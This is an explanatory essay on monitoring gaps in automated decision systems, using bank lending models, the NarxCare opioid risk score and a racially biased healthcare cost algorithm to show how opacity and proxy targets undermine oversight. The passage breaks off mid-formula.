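# Monitoring gaps in automated systems: how lack of transparency can undermine legitimacy

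## What is a monitoring gap?

A monitoring gap exists when someone with a duty or right to check an automated system lacks the information they need to judge and correct it. These systems score or rank people, or make decisions about them, such as who gets a loan, which patient gets extra care or which welfare claim an agency investigates. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote, while many others use machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from records of past cases. The organization that uses the system, called the deployer, must keep its power over people within limits set by law, contracts and its own policies. Overseers who cannot see what the system does cannot tell whether the deployer is staying within those limits.

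Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) set out the idea for company boards and managers in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit research body. They pair the monitoring gap with a control gap, where those in charge cannot make a system do what they intend, whether or not they can see what it does. They start from the ordinary chain of authority inside an organisation.

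### A loan decision with and without a model

In a bank that uses no AI, the board sets strategy and broad policy and delegates the rest to management. Managers turn the strategy into objectives and detailed rules, which they pass to front-line staff along with some discretion for cases the rules don't cover or leave unclear. A loan officer then deals with the applicant. The strategy may be poor, the rules may not serve it, or the officer may ignore a good rule. But each handover is from one person to another, and a manager who wonders about a refusal can ask the officer who made it.

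Now the bank brings in a model. Developers run a learning algorithm on the card transactions and credit histories of past customers, some of whom repaid their loans and some of whom did not. The algorithm finds the patterns that go with repayment and produces a second algorithm, the model, which takes a new applicant's history and returns the probability that this person will repay. The system uses that probability, with any other relevant considerations, to approve or refuse the loan. Managers now give their instructions to developers, who turn the objective into mathematics and supply the data, and the machine produces and applies the detailed rules.

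The simplest way to turn a probability into a decision is to set a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected profit on a loan is 1,000*p* − 9,000(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.9. A bank that cares only about profit would therefore lend above 0.9. The model does not determine this cut-off. If a cautious manager raises it to 0.93, applicants who score 0.91 or 0.92 would be refused, even though the model has not changed.

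The loan officer had also been a source of information. Applicants who thought a refusal was absurd said so on the spot, and a competent manager soon heard about it. Automated systems may be bad at receiving such complaints, as Caetano and colleagues point out, and people may not bother to complain if they expect the system to ignore them. An officer would also query an income that looked impossibly high, whereas software checks for this only if someone has programmed it to. Even then, banks did not see everything. Caetano and colleagues concede in a footnote that an organisation that never measures its human decisions may be "in the dark" about their quality too.

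### Three lines of defence

Large companies commonly divide the work of checking into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business itself, which makes the loans and manages their risks. The second is a risk and compliance department, which advises on the rules and checks that staff follow them and use their discretion reasonably. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board.

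The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, now calls this the Three Lines Model. The IIA says the board relies on reports from management, internal audit and others to do its job. People sometimes call internal audit the board's "eyes and ears". Directors rarely watch a loan officer at work, so when a lower line loses sight of something, the board usually does too.

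Each line relies on something that is lost when a trained model makes the decisions. First-line managers could read the rules, because they had written them, and could talk to the staff who applied them. The model's rules may be unreadable, and the developers who could explain them use technical language. Compliance officers used to compare conduct with a rule book, but no rule book contains the patterns that the algorithm found. Auditors are used to asking people why they made a decision, but the system may keep no record of reasons that an auditor can follow.

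In late 2025, Australia's prudential regulator examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees for these weaknesses, and it reported the results in a letter to the firms it supervises (APRA, 2026). Many boards were still acquiring the technical literacy to challenge management on AI, and APRA saw too much reliance on vendors' presentations and summaries. Controls over monitoring after deployment were weak. Many risk and audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, and firms relied on one-off or sample-based checks, which are poorly suited to models that change and degrade over time. Loan application processing was among the AI uses that many firms were already trialling or introducing. The letter uses words like "many" and "few" instead of counts, so it shows that large firms have these problems at every level but not how common the problems are.

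### Monitoring gaps and control gaps

For Caetano and colleagues, monitoring means the mechanisms that make managers and the board aware of what their subordinates do, so that they can exercise control. They give five examples of how it can break down once AI arrives:

- The rules for dealing with customers, now machine-made, may be unreadable, so that managers and auditors struggle to understand or challenge them.
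- The system may make decisions without leaving reasons that an auditor can use.
- Developers' work is highly technical, and general managers may not understand what developers tell them about it.
- People watch their own conduct as they deal with a customer and adjust it to the context. A machine cannot judge how reasonable its own conduct is.
- The system works from data about a person, which is a very crude approximation of the person.

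A monitoring gap exists when an overseer is short of information. Unreadable rules, missing reasons and technical language all cause this directly. The points about self-checking and crude data concern the front line, where things a loan officer would have noticed are now missed. This also leads to monitoring gaps, because the officer used to report them to the overseer.

Control, in the same account, means management's powers of delegation and instruction. Suppose a grocery firm tells its marketing system to maximise sales, and the system spends its whole budget advertising unhealthy food. This is a control gap, because the marketing manager can see every advertisement and sales figure but never thought to include a limit in the instruction. A monitoring gap arises when an auditor asks a bank why it refused a particular applicant and finds no usable record. The model may be doing exactly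 what management wants, but the auditor has no way of knowing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction from the overseer's perspective. It defines human oversight as requiring people to monitor a system and intervene in it. To intervene, they need both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to do so. A monitoring gap removes the understanding, while a control gap can remove the power and leave the understanding intact. Some failures do both, such as when no one is clearly accountable for a system and so nobody listens for problems or fixes them.

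Caetano and colleagues define monitoring in terms of managers and boards but apply the term more widely, for instance to doctors who use an opioid risk score called NarxCare without knowing what data or objectives went into it. That wider use seems right, because a regulator, a court or a professional using the system can lack needed information just as a director can.

### Five things an overseer may be unable to see

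An overseer needs to know five things about a system: its inputs, target, decision rule and threshold, performance, and actual use. In the loan example, any one of these can be hidden while the others are visible.

A monitoring gap can arise in a system's inputs. A bank may have the full formula for a score it buys, including the weight on "income", and still not know whether the income figure comes from a payslip or a data broker's estimate. It may also fail to notice that a faulty feed has started recording monthly pay as annual pay. APRA found that firms can know little about the training data and the vendor's own suppliers behind a model they depend on, which limits how far they can test it themselves.

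The target is the measured quantity that a model learns to predict. A bank's staff may know every input, weight and cut-off, and may count defaults carefully, without knowing whether the score ranks people by how likely they are to repay or by how much profit they will bring. The two rankings can differ, since a customer who clears every bill early is a safe borrower but may earn the bank very little. A profit score and a repayment score look alike on paper because each is a set of weights, so the clearest evidence of which one a bank has is the developers' record of what they trained the model to predict.

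*Beware the gap* (2024), a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) of AI use at 23 financial firms, describes a real case of a hidden decision rule. One firm used a model to score the risk that a consumer would default, and the score was one input into decisions that could end in a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after the model went live, an internal report to a senior committee called it a "black box" and said that no one could explain the variables or their effect on an applicant's score. The firm could see the scores and knew what they predicted and where they were used, but could not explain how the model produced them. The internal report also called the model "stable", which offers little reassurance because the report acknowledged that the firm's ability to monitor the model was limited. The firm used the model for several more months before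 replacing it with a simpler one.

A threshold can be the only thing missing. A regulator might have the complete model but not know whether the bank's threshold for lending is 0.90 or 0.93.

Performance can easily go unchecked because nothing forces anyone to check it. A firm may have documented every design choice without counting the system's errors since launch. Models also degrade, sometimes for only one group of people, which is why Caetano and colleagues want firms to track results for particular groups as well as overall. Lending has a further gap that better documentation will not close. A bank learns which approved borrowers default, and these are its false negatives, the bad risks the model failed to flag. It does not normally learn which refused applicants would have repaid, so it cannot identify most of its false positives.

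Vendors tend not to know how their systems are actually used. A vendor may know the data, the target, the formula and the test results, but not whether loan officers treat the score as advice or as a final decision. It may not know that the bank has started to use the score for a different product, which Caetano and colleagues call "domain creep". Deployers can also be unaware of how their own staff use AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of practitioners at workshops held by the US standards agency NIST. One difficulty they raised was not knowing which employees were using which systems, including on personal devices.

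A description of a monitoring gap is therefore incomplete unless it says who lacks the information. In these examples, the vendor cannot see how its product is used, the bank cannot see where the data came from, and a regulator may see neither until it asks. Rao and colleagues likewise found, in both the literature and the workshops, that developers and hosts of AI systems have only partial information, and that a developer does not learn how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Their main concern is generative AI, but knowledge is divided between vendor and deployer in the same way for a credit score.

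Overseers also differ in what they need. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs; systemic oversight, which monitors many cases for faults and redesigns or retrains the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the bank, a loan officer reviewing one application needs the reasons for that score. The team that maintains the model needs error rates over thousands of loans, and a compliance officer needs refusal rates for the groups that discrimination law protects. A list of reasons for each refusal would help the loan officer much more than the other two. Missing information is not always a gap, since a supervisor who can do the whole job with reliable data on outcomes does not need the source code.

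### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when it is hard to see how it works. The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state hides its method to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise, since most overseers cannot read code even when it is public. The third is complexity. A machine-learning model can combine so many inputs, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even the specialists who built it cannot follow how it reached a particular result.

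Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A right of access addresses secrecy but does not make a complex system easier to understand. Training or hiring helps a manager who cannot understand a model's documentation, but not one whose vendor refuses to provide it.

It also separates being complex from being unmonitored, which people often link. A credit score might be a simple sum of five numbers, but the bank cannot see that rule if the vendor keeps it secret. Overseers can, however, closely monitor some very complicated models from the outside. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) asked how far experts could check AI systems against two sets of government purchasing rules, and judged that monitoring a metric is relatively easy once someone has chosen it. Without anyone reading the model's internal rules, software can learn what normal operation looks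 like and raise an alarm when the inputs, the outputs, the model's confidence or a measure of fairness moves away from it.

This approach can miss unforeseen harms because someone has to specify in advance what counts as abnormal. Watching many metrics at once also produces both false alarms and missed problems. Shen and colleagues assume that qualified experts are available to do the checking, but APRA found that many risk and audit teams lacked them.

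An overseer can have a monitoring gap even when a system is hardly opaque, because opacity is a property of the system and a monitoring gap is a state of the overseer. The lender in ASIC's case had a model that was hard to explain. It had also built that model with "limited understanding" of a third-party platform, left critical elements out of the documentation and set up no monitoring process, so a simpler model would also have gone unmonitored.

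### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether a monitoring gap undermines a system's legitimacy depends first on what legitimacy means. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses. An institution has sociological, or accepted, legitimacy when people widely believe that it has the right to rule. It has normative legitimacy when it does have that right, whatever people believe. A lender may be trusted by all its customers and still exceed its authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, writers once asked about legitimacy only for states, but much of the current literature finds this too narrow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the word in the sociological sense and applies it to private companies, such as those that run search engines.

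Caetano and colleagues also use the accepted sense. They define legitimacy as "general acceptance" of an authority's right to exercise power within a certain scope, and warn that losing it can lead to lawsuits, departing customers and a damaged reputation. Their examples do not quite fit this definition. They count unlawful conduct as a failure of legitimacy, including the Australian welfare-debt scheme known as Robodebt, but whether a debt is lawful does not depend on public opinion. In the accepted sense, a monitoring gap does not harm a bank's legitimacy until an outsider notices it. In the normative sense, it may do so already, if the right to decide about people carries a duty to know how one is deciding.

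## What could doctors and patients see of an opioid risk score?

NarxCare is software that helps American doctors and pharmacists review a patient's history of addictive prescription drugs. Bamboo Health, a Kentucky company formerly called Appriss Health, makes it. Nearly every US state has a prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the opioids, sedatives and stimulants that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare turns a patient's entries into graphs and three-digit scores. One aim was to catch "doctor shopping", where a patient gets the same kind of drug from several doctors who do not know about each other.

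In 2022, Caetano and colleagues used NarxCare to show how a lack of transparency can undermine legitimacy. They argued that doctors who did not know its data or objectives could not judge whether to accept its warning about a patient. Bamboo Health has since published much more about the scores, so we can now check what the formulas contain and what is still hidden.

### Who sees the scores, and who complained

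More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors often see its scores at the top of a patient's record or beside the vital signs, according to the company's manual, *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023). Patients have no direct access to them. The company repeatedly warns doctors and pharmacists not to give or refuse a drug solely because of a score.

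Many patients believe that this happens anyway. *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (Medscape Medical News, 2025) quoted Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a pain patients' group, who said that people have no way to "see, challenge, or correct errors in their score". Another advocate, Kate Nicholson, worried about patients of group practices, who can appear to have many prescribers when they go to only one clinic. Caetano and colleagues cite a *Wired* article in which other patients had received contradictory information about whether their past diagnoses or the location of their appointments counted. The article also suggested that buying medicine for a chronically ill pet could affect the owner's score.

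Some doctors object too. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that Lynn Webster, a pain specialist, told Pain News Network that physicians need to know what goes into a score so they can override it. In a later interview for Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, Webster warned that a risk label in a patient's chart can take on a "false authority". The American Medical Association has encouraged Bamboo Health to submit its algorithms to peer review, and its president-elect told Medscape that many people give the score much more emphasis than they should.

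These individual accounts and campaigners' views do not show how often a score leads to a refusal. Doctors have other reasons to refuse. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article critical of the scores, says that most states require doctors to check the database before prescribing, and that the federal Drug Enforcement Administration uses it to look for overprescribers. A doctor who fears an investigation might turn a patient away after reading the raw prescription list. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* reports that it is unclear how much doctors and pharmacists rely on the scores themselves.

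### How the Narx Score works

NarxCare gives each patient three Narx Scores, for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants. The software first measures factors such as the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the total dose and the number of days on which prescriptions overlap. It measures each factor over four periods, the longest of which is two years. It then converts each measurement to a value from 0 to 99, which is roughly the patient's percentile among everyone in the state's database. In one of the manual's examples, a patient who received opioids equivalent to 4,800 milligrams of morphine in 60 days gets a value of 90, meaning the dose was higher than for 90% of that population.

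The software averages each factor over the four periods and then takes a weighted average of the factors. Bamboo Health works through a narcotics score for an imaginary patient:

| Factor | Average value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 57 | 2 | 114 |
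| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The last digit of a Narx Score is the number of active prescriptions, and this patient has two, so the score is 632.

If the patient had instead used few doctors and pharmacies, with a value of 20 for each, the total would fall to 406 and the average to about 51, for a score of 512. Even if none of the prescriptions overlapped, the average would be between 36 and 37. Heavy use of prescribed opioids is therefore enough for a middling score, without any sign of doctor shopping. A middling score is also higher than most patients' scores, which a busy pharmacist might not realize. In the state whose figures the manual gives, about 85% of patients score below 300 and fewer than one in 20 score 500 or more.

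Very different patients can have the same score. The manual describes a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotics score of 671, and it notes that he may simply attend a clinic with many staff. It also describes a woman who takes only sedatives and has never received an opioid, but whose narcotics score is 30. The designers added this "awareness value" because combining sedatives with opioids is dangerous. A doctor who did not know about it could easily mistake the score for evidence of past opioid use. Bamboo Health therefore tells doctors to look at the prescriptions behind a score.

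### Testing the Narx Score

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) compared Narx Scores with results from ASSIST, a World Health Organization screening questionnaire that asks people about their own drug and alcohol use. They studied nearly 1,500 patients with opioid prescriptions in Ohio and Indiana. Both methods rated 37% of the patients as low-risk and 32.3% as moderate or high-risk. Another 17.2% were false positives, flagged only by the Narx Score, and the remaining 13% or so were false negatives, flagged only by the questionnaire.

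These percentages are shares of all the patients, which makes the errors look smaller than they are. Only 54.2% of the patients were low-risk on the questionnaire, and the Narx Score flagged nearly a third of that group (17.2% of all the patients).

The study also reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Kappa measures how far two methods agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

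Kappa is 0 when two methods agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two methods agreed on 69.3% of patients, but because each put about half the patients in the higher-risk group, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. These figures give a kappa of about 0.39, slightly above the published figure. Both values are usually described as fair agreement at best.

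Cochran and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the score could be a useful first screen, with 86.5% accuracy. That figure is the sum of 37%, 32.3% and 17.2%, so it counts the false positives as successes. They reasoned that these patients would benefit from a closer look at their pain because they tended to report disability, poor health and worse pain. This makes sense if a high score leads a doctor to ask about pain, but if the doctor refuses the drug instead, these patients suffer most from the error.

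The study has other limits. It used one year of data from a convenience sample in two states. Its benchmark was what patients said about themselves, and it did not follow them to see who overdosed. The researchers also used machine learning to find the cut-offs that worked best, and a pharmacist may use different ones.

### The cancer figure

Caetano and colleagues write that 20% of NarxCare's erroneous flags were on cancer patients. This is a mistake that other accounts of NarxCare could easily repeat. The figure comes from *Doctor and pharmacy shopping* (Delcher, Harris and colleagues, 2021), which applied a common definition of doctor and pharmacy shopping to prescription records and found that about 20% of the patients who met it had a cancer diagnosis. The study did not test NarxCare. Caetano and colleagues cite it through the *Wired* article, and somewhere along the way the finding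 was misattributed to NarxCare.

The original finding is still relevant because cancer patients often need several specialists, and extra prescribers and pharmacies raise a Narx Score. Caetano and colleagues complained that doctors could not tell whether NarxCare compensated for this. The manual now shows that it cannot, because the formula contains no diagnoses. The 20% figure does not show how many patients with high Narx Scores have cancer.

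### The Overdose Risk Score

NarxCare also shows an Overdose Risk Score, which runs from 000 to 999 and works differently. Its developers started with more than 5,000 people who, according to autopsies, had died of an unintentional overdose. They matched these people by age and gender to 500,000 patients who used controlled drugs in the same period and did not die of an overdose. The records came from one Midwestern state and covered 2013 to 2016.

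The developers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that finds the weights that best separate two groups. If *p* is the modelled probability of belonging to the group that died, the model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₉*x*₉

where the *x*'s are nine facts from the prescription database and the *b*'s are their weights. The most important input is the total opioid dose over the past year, with 25–30% of the weight. The last three have less than 1% each. The manual gives these rough shares but not the weights themselves, so a doctor cannot recalculate a patient's score.

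Bamboo Health described this score in the 2023 manual as an indicator "of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". But in its later answers to frequently asked questions, the company states that the score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose, now or in the future. It also says the score is unlike a credit score because credit scores are predictive.

This is partly right, because the developers chose to include about 100 survivors for every death, so the model's output is not a patient's real chance of dying. But the model still uses past outcomes to rank new people, as a lender's repayment model does. The manual also describes the Overdose Risk Score as "more predictive than any one factor" and reports its accuracy with the usual measures for a predictive model. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues,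 2023) had already reported a similar conflict. Marketing materials described the score as a way of raising awareness, while user guides recommended specific actions for particular score ranges.

Outsiders still read the score as a measure of risk. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, a surgical study from 2026, explains that higher scores mean a higher risk of overdose. It then uses the scores to study which patients are dissatisfied after a hip replacement, which is very different from the score's original purpose.

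### How accurate is it?

On the original data, the score flagged 57% of the people who died (its sensitivity) and correctly left 81% of the survivors unflagged (its specificity). The manual also gives a precision of 75%, which would normally mean that three out of four flagged patients died. But in a group with 100 survivors for every death, the precision would be only about 3%, because the score would flag 57 of every 100 people who died and 1,900 of every 10,000 who survived. The 75% fits only a sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors, since 57 / (57 + 19) is 0.75, and the manual does not mention such a sample.

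Precision can be low in practice. Anson describes a study of a rival product, an opioid risk score from the health records company Epic, that followed some 700,000 primary care patients. Only about 7% of those rated high-risk had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid addiction within a year.

Bamboo Health also tested its own score on about 400 patients who died and 32,000 others from a second state, between 2017 and 2023. The score flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not, which is barely better than flagging people at random. The odds of death were still 4.4 times as high for patients who scored 500 or more as for those who scored below 200, but more than half of the people who died had scored below 200.

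The company gives plausible reasons for the decline. Illicit drugs, which do not appear in a prescription database, had become a much larger cause of overdose deaths. More people were also taking medicines such as buprenorphine to treat opioid addiction. The model counts these medicines as part of the opioid dose, so getting treatment can raise a patient's score.

Bamboo Health reports that a second version of the model performs better. It describes that version in separate documents, and its public answers now mention ten inputs, while the 2023 manual lists nine. A doctor who has read the manual may therefore be relying on a description of the wrong version.

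In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the first version of the score from the manual. They tested several kinds of model using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with 0.75 in the manual. They suggested that undisclosed inputs, undocumented data preparation or a flaw in how the vendor built its sample might explain the difference.

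Much of the gap in precision comes from how common the outcome was in each dataset. About 1% of the Californian patients had the outcome that Wang and colleagues were predicting, compared with about 11% of patients in the insurance data. A model with the sensitivity and specificity that Bamboo Health published would have a precision of about 3% at the first rate and 27% at the second. The outcomes also differed, because the researchers had no record of overdose deaths and used addiction treatment and opioid-related diagnoses instead. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the formula has an undisclosed component. The comparison went wrong because the manual left out how many deaths and survivors were in the sample behind the 75% figure.

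None of these tests measures whether patients do better when their doctors see the score. According to McElfresh and colleagues, no one had evaluated this for the Overdose Risk Score as of 2023. They compare the score with STORM, a tool the Veterans Health Administration built to predict overdoses and suicides. Its developers tested STORM on more than 1.1 million patients, and researchers ran randomised evaluations of its effect on care. Researchers also found that STORM performs worse for veterans who are older, female or not white. No public analysis of this kind exists for NarxCare, so its critics cannot tell whether it has the same problem.

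### The dispute over hidden data

*Dosing Discrimination* asserts that Bamboo Health draws on court records and on patients' histories of crime and sexual trauma. The claim has some basis, since Axios reported that the company, then called Appriss, once published information that the data could include criminal history, health records and insurance claims. Bamboo Health says that NarxCare has never analysed any of these.

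The published formulas support the company's account. All the inputs come from state prescription databases, and they do not include race, insurance or payment method. Four states have asked NarxCare to show extra information, such as a patient's overdose history, but according to the manual these additions do not change the scores. Critics may have mistaken what the software could do for what it did. However, the list of inputs comes from the company, and outside researchers cannot confirm it because they do not have the model.

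Leaving out race and income does not make a score fair. *Dosing Discrimination* also argues that the scores probably run too high for people who are poor, live in rural areas or have several illnesses. This concern does not depend on secret data, since a patient without a regular doctor may get prescriptions from several prescribers in a year just by going to urgent care, which could raise their score.

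### The petitions to the FDA

In May 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit, petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send Bamboo Health a warning letter and begin a mandatory recall. Bamboo Health maintained that the software was exempt because it makes no clinical recommendations. The FDA denied the petition on 21 July 2023, saying that requests for enforcement are outside the scope of the petition process. It did not rule on whether NarxCare is a medical device or whether the scores are safe.

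In March 2025, the Doctor Patient Forum filed a second petition, asking the FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as a medical device and to make companies disclose such algorithms for independent review. The petition had received more than 1,000 comments by May, according to Medscape. In April 2026, the FDA's list of petitions still showed no answer.

### Who can see what

Bamboo Health rejects the charge that NarxCare is a black box. It says it gives its clients "comprehensive information", including the inputs and their weighting. Patients are not clients, but they can ask their state for a copy of their prescription record and have mistakes in it corrected. They can also read the 2023 manual, which Idaho's licensing agency has put online. What each party can see now depends on its position:

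| Party | Can see | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The full models, their weights and the test data | What a doctor or pharmacist did because of a score |
| State | The prescription database, and the inputs and weighting the vendor supplies | In most states, a published test of the scores on its own residents |
| Doctor or pharmacist | The scores, the prescriptions behind them and the vendor's guidance | The exact weights of the Overdose Risk Score, and how often it is wrong for patients like theirs |
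| Patient | Their own prescription record, on request, and the public manual | Their scores, unless someone with access shares them |
| Outside researcher | The manual and, with permission, anonymised prescription records | The working model and the details of the vendor's tests |

Doctors can see much more than Caetano and colleagues supposed, at least if they have time to read a 30-page manual. They know the score's inputs and can look up every prescription. But they still lack good evidence of how well the score performs, which they need to decide how much weight to give it.

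Refusals to fill a prescription are especially hard to track because the state databases record only the drugs that pharmacies dispense. If the patient then fills the prescription elsewhere, the database shows only that they have used another pharmacy, which can raise their score.

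## How can an overseer tell what a system is optimising?

Bamboo Health trained the Overdose Risk Score on overdose deaths but now denies that it predicts them. Such confusion arises easily because a system's objective has several layers, and an overseer who knows one may be badly wrong about another. The deployer states a purpose. Developers choose a target for the model to predict and a loss function, which is the penalty for errors during training. Someone sets the threshold at which a score leads to a decision. The vendor and the deployer also have financial incentives, which can influence all these choices.

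### The layers of an objective

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctor. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited.

The stated purpose is to help the patients who would benefit most. Measuring benefit directly is difficult because it means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Developers then look for a measurable proxy for need, often choosing the cost of a patient's care over the next year. This puts the target two steps away from the purpose, because cost is a proxy for need, which is itself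 a proxy for benefit.

Two developers who choose the same target can still build different models if they use different loss functions. Suppose ten patients have identical records, but nine will cost $1,000 each and the tenth will cost $91,000. If the loss is the square of each error, the best single prediction for all ten is their average cost, $10,000. If the loss is the absolute size of each error, the best prediction is their median cost, $1,000. A patient who is certain to cost $5,000 would rank below these ten under the first loss function and above them under the second. A hospital that knows only that its software "predicts cost" therefore cannot tell which of these patients the software would rank higher.

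The threshold can also depart from the programme's goal. In the lending example, it came from the profit on a loan, but in a care programme it may reflect the number of places. A patient whose health has not changed could then qualify one year and miss out the next because other people have become sicker. Training usually counts errors across all patients, most of whom are fairly healthy, but the programme depends on ranking people correctly near the threshold.

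Financial incentives can affect every layer. *Introducing the Team Card*, an article on the governance of medical AI, points out that the same tool could be used to reduce healthcare costs or to increase access to care. Cost is a sensible target for reducing spending but a doubtful one for increasing access. Obermeyer and colleagues thought the vendor's choice of cost was reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money. The conflict would be sharper for a vendor whose fee depended on how much care an insurer denied. An overseer would have to look for that incentive in the contract, since it might not appear in the code.

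### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Obermeyer and colleagues had access that outside researchers seldom get. They could see the software's inputs, scores and target, and could link them to patients' later health and costs. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

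The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If *R* is the score and *Y* is what later happens to a patient, their test for the absence of bias was

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

where E means the average. In other words, the same score should go with the same average outcome in both groups, a property called calibration. The researchers ran the test with health as the outcome and again with cost.

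The score did not measure health consistently for Black and White patients. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

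The score looked fair on cost, however. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The software did not use race as an input, but a model that accurately predicted this lower spending would still underestimate Black patients' needs.

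This is why the usual accuracy checks were falsely reassuring. They compared the score with cost, which developers had trained it to predict. The Society of Actuaries had done this when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the case to illustrate "label bias", where the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the one that matters. Explaining the model would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. According to *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024), an explanation would probably show that cost was important to the score, but not that unequal access to care made cost a poor measure of need.

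### What changing the target did

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers tested them on a third of the data, which they had held back from training. The results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores were:

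| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did very badly on the others. The target had a much larger effect on who was in the group, and the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

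The study's abstract reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was trying to predict, which no real model could know in advance. Its result measures how large the disparity was, and the 14.1% and 26.7% in the table are a better guide to what a new target would achieve.

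Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised their share to 26.9%.

The vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The vendor had chosen the original target and already had the data to test it, and Obermeyer and colleagues present the bias as inadvertent. Full access to a system does not help much unless someone compares the system's target with its purpose.

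### Choosing a better yardstick

An auditor who wants to make that comparison needs a separate measure of need, and every available measure has flaws. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had less access to care, the count may have understated how sick they were, in which case the true disparity was larger than the study found.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, sets three conditions for such a measure. It must not depend on the training target, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the data pipeline that feeds the model. If no measure meets all three conditions, the framework treats the audit result as informative only, and the next step is to find better data. In this case, blood tests seem closer to meeting the conditions than diagnoses do, because the care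 software already used diagnosis codes as inputs.

Giving a model more data can make its selections worse if it is predicting the wrong target. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) re-examined the care programme using synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues that closely resembled the originals. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 128 facts about patients' current health, and the other added past spending and demographic details, for 150 inputs in total. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

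Their mathematics explains how this can happen. Let *X* be a patient's current health, *Y* their true need and *C* the larger model's prediction. If both models predict cost as well as their inputs allow, and cost and need are on the same scale, then adding the extra inputs changes the average squared error on need by

E[Var(*C* | *X*)] − 2E[Cov(*C*, *Y* | *X*)]

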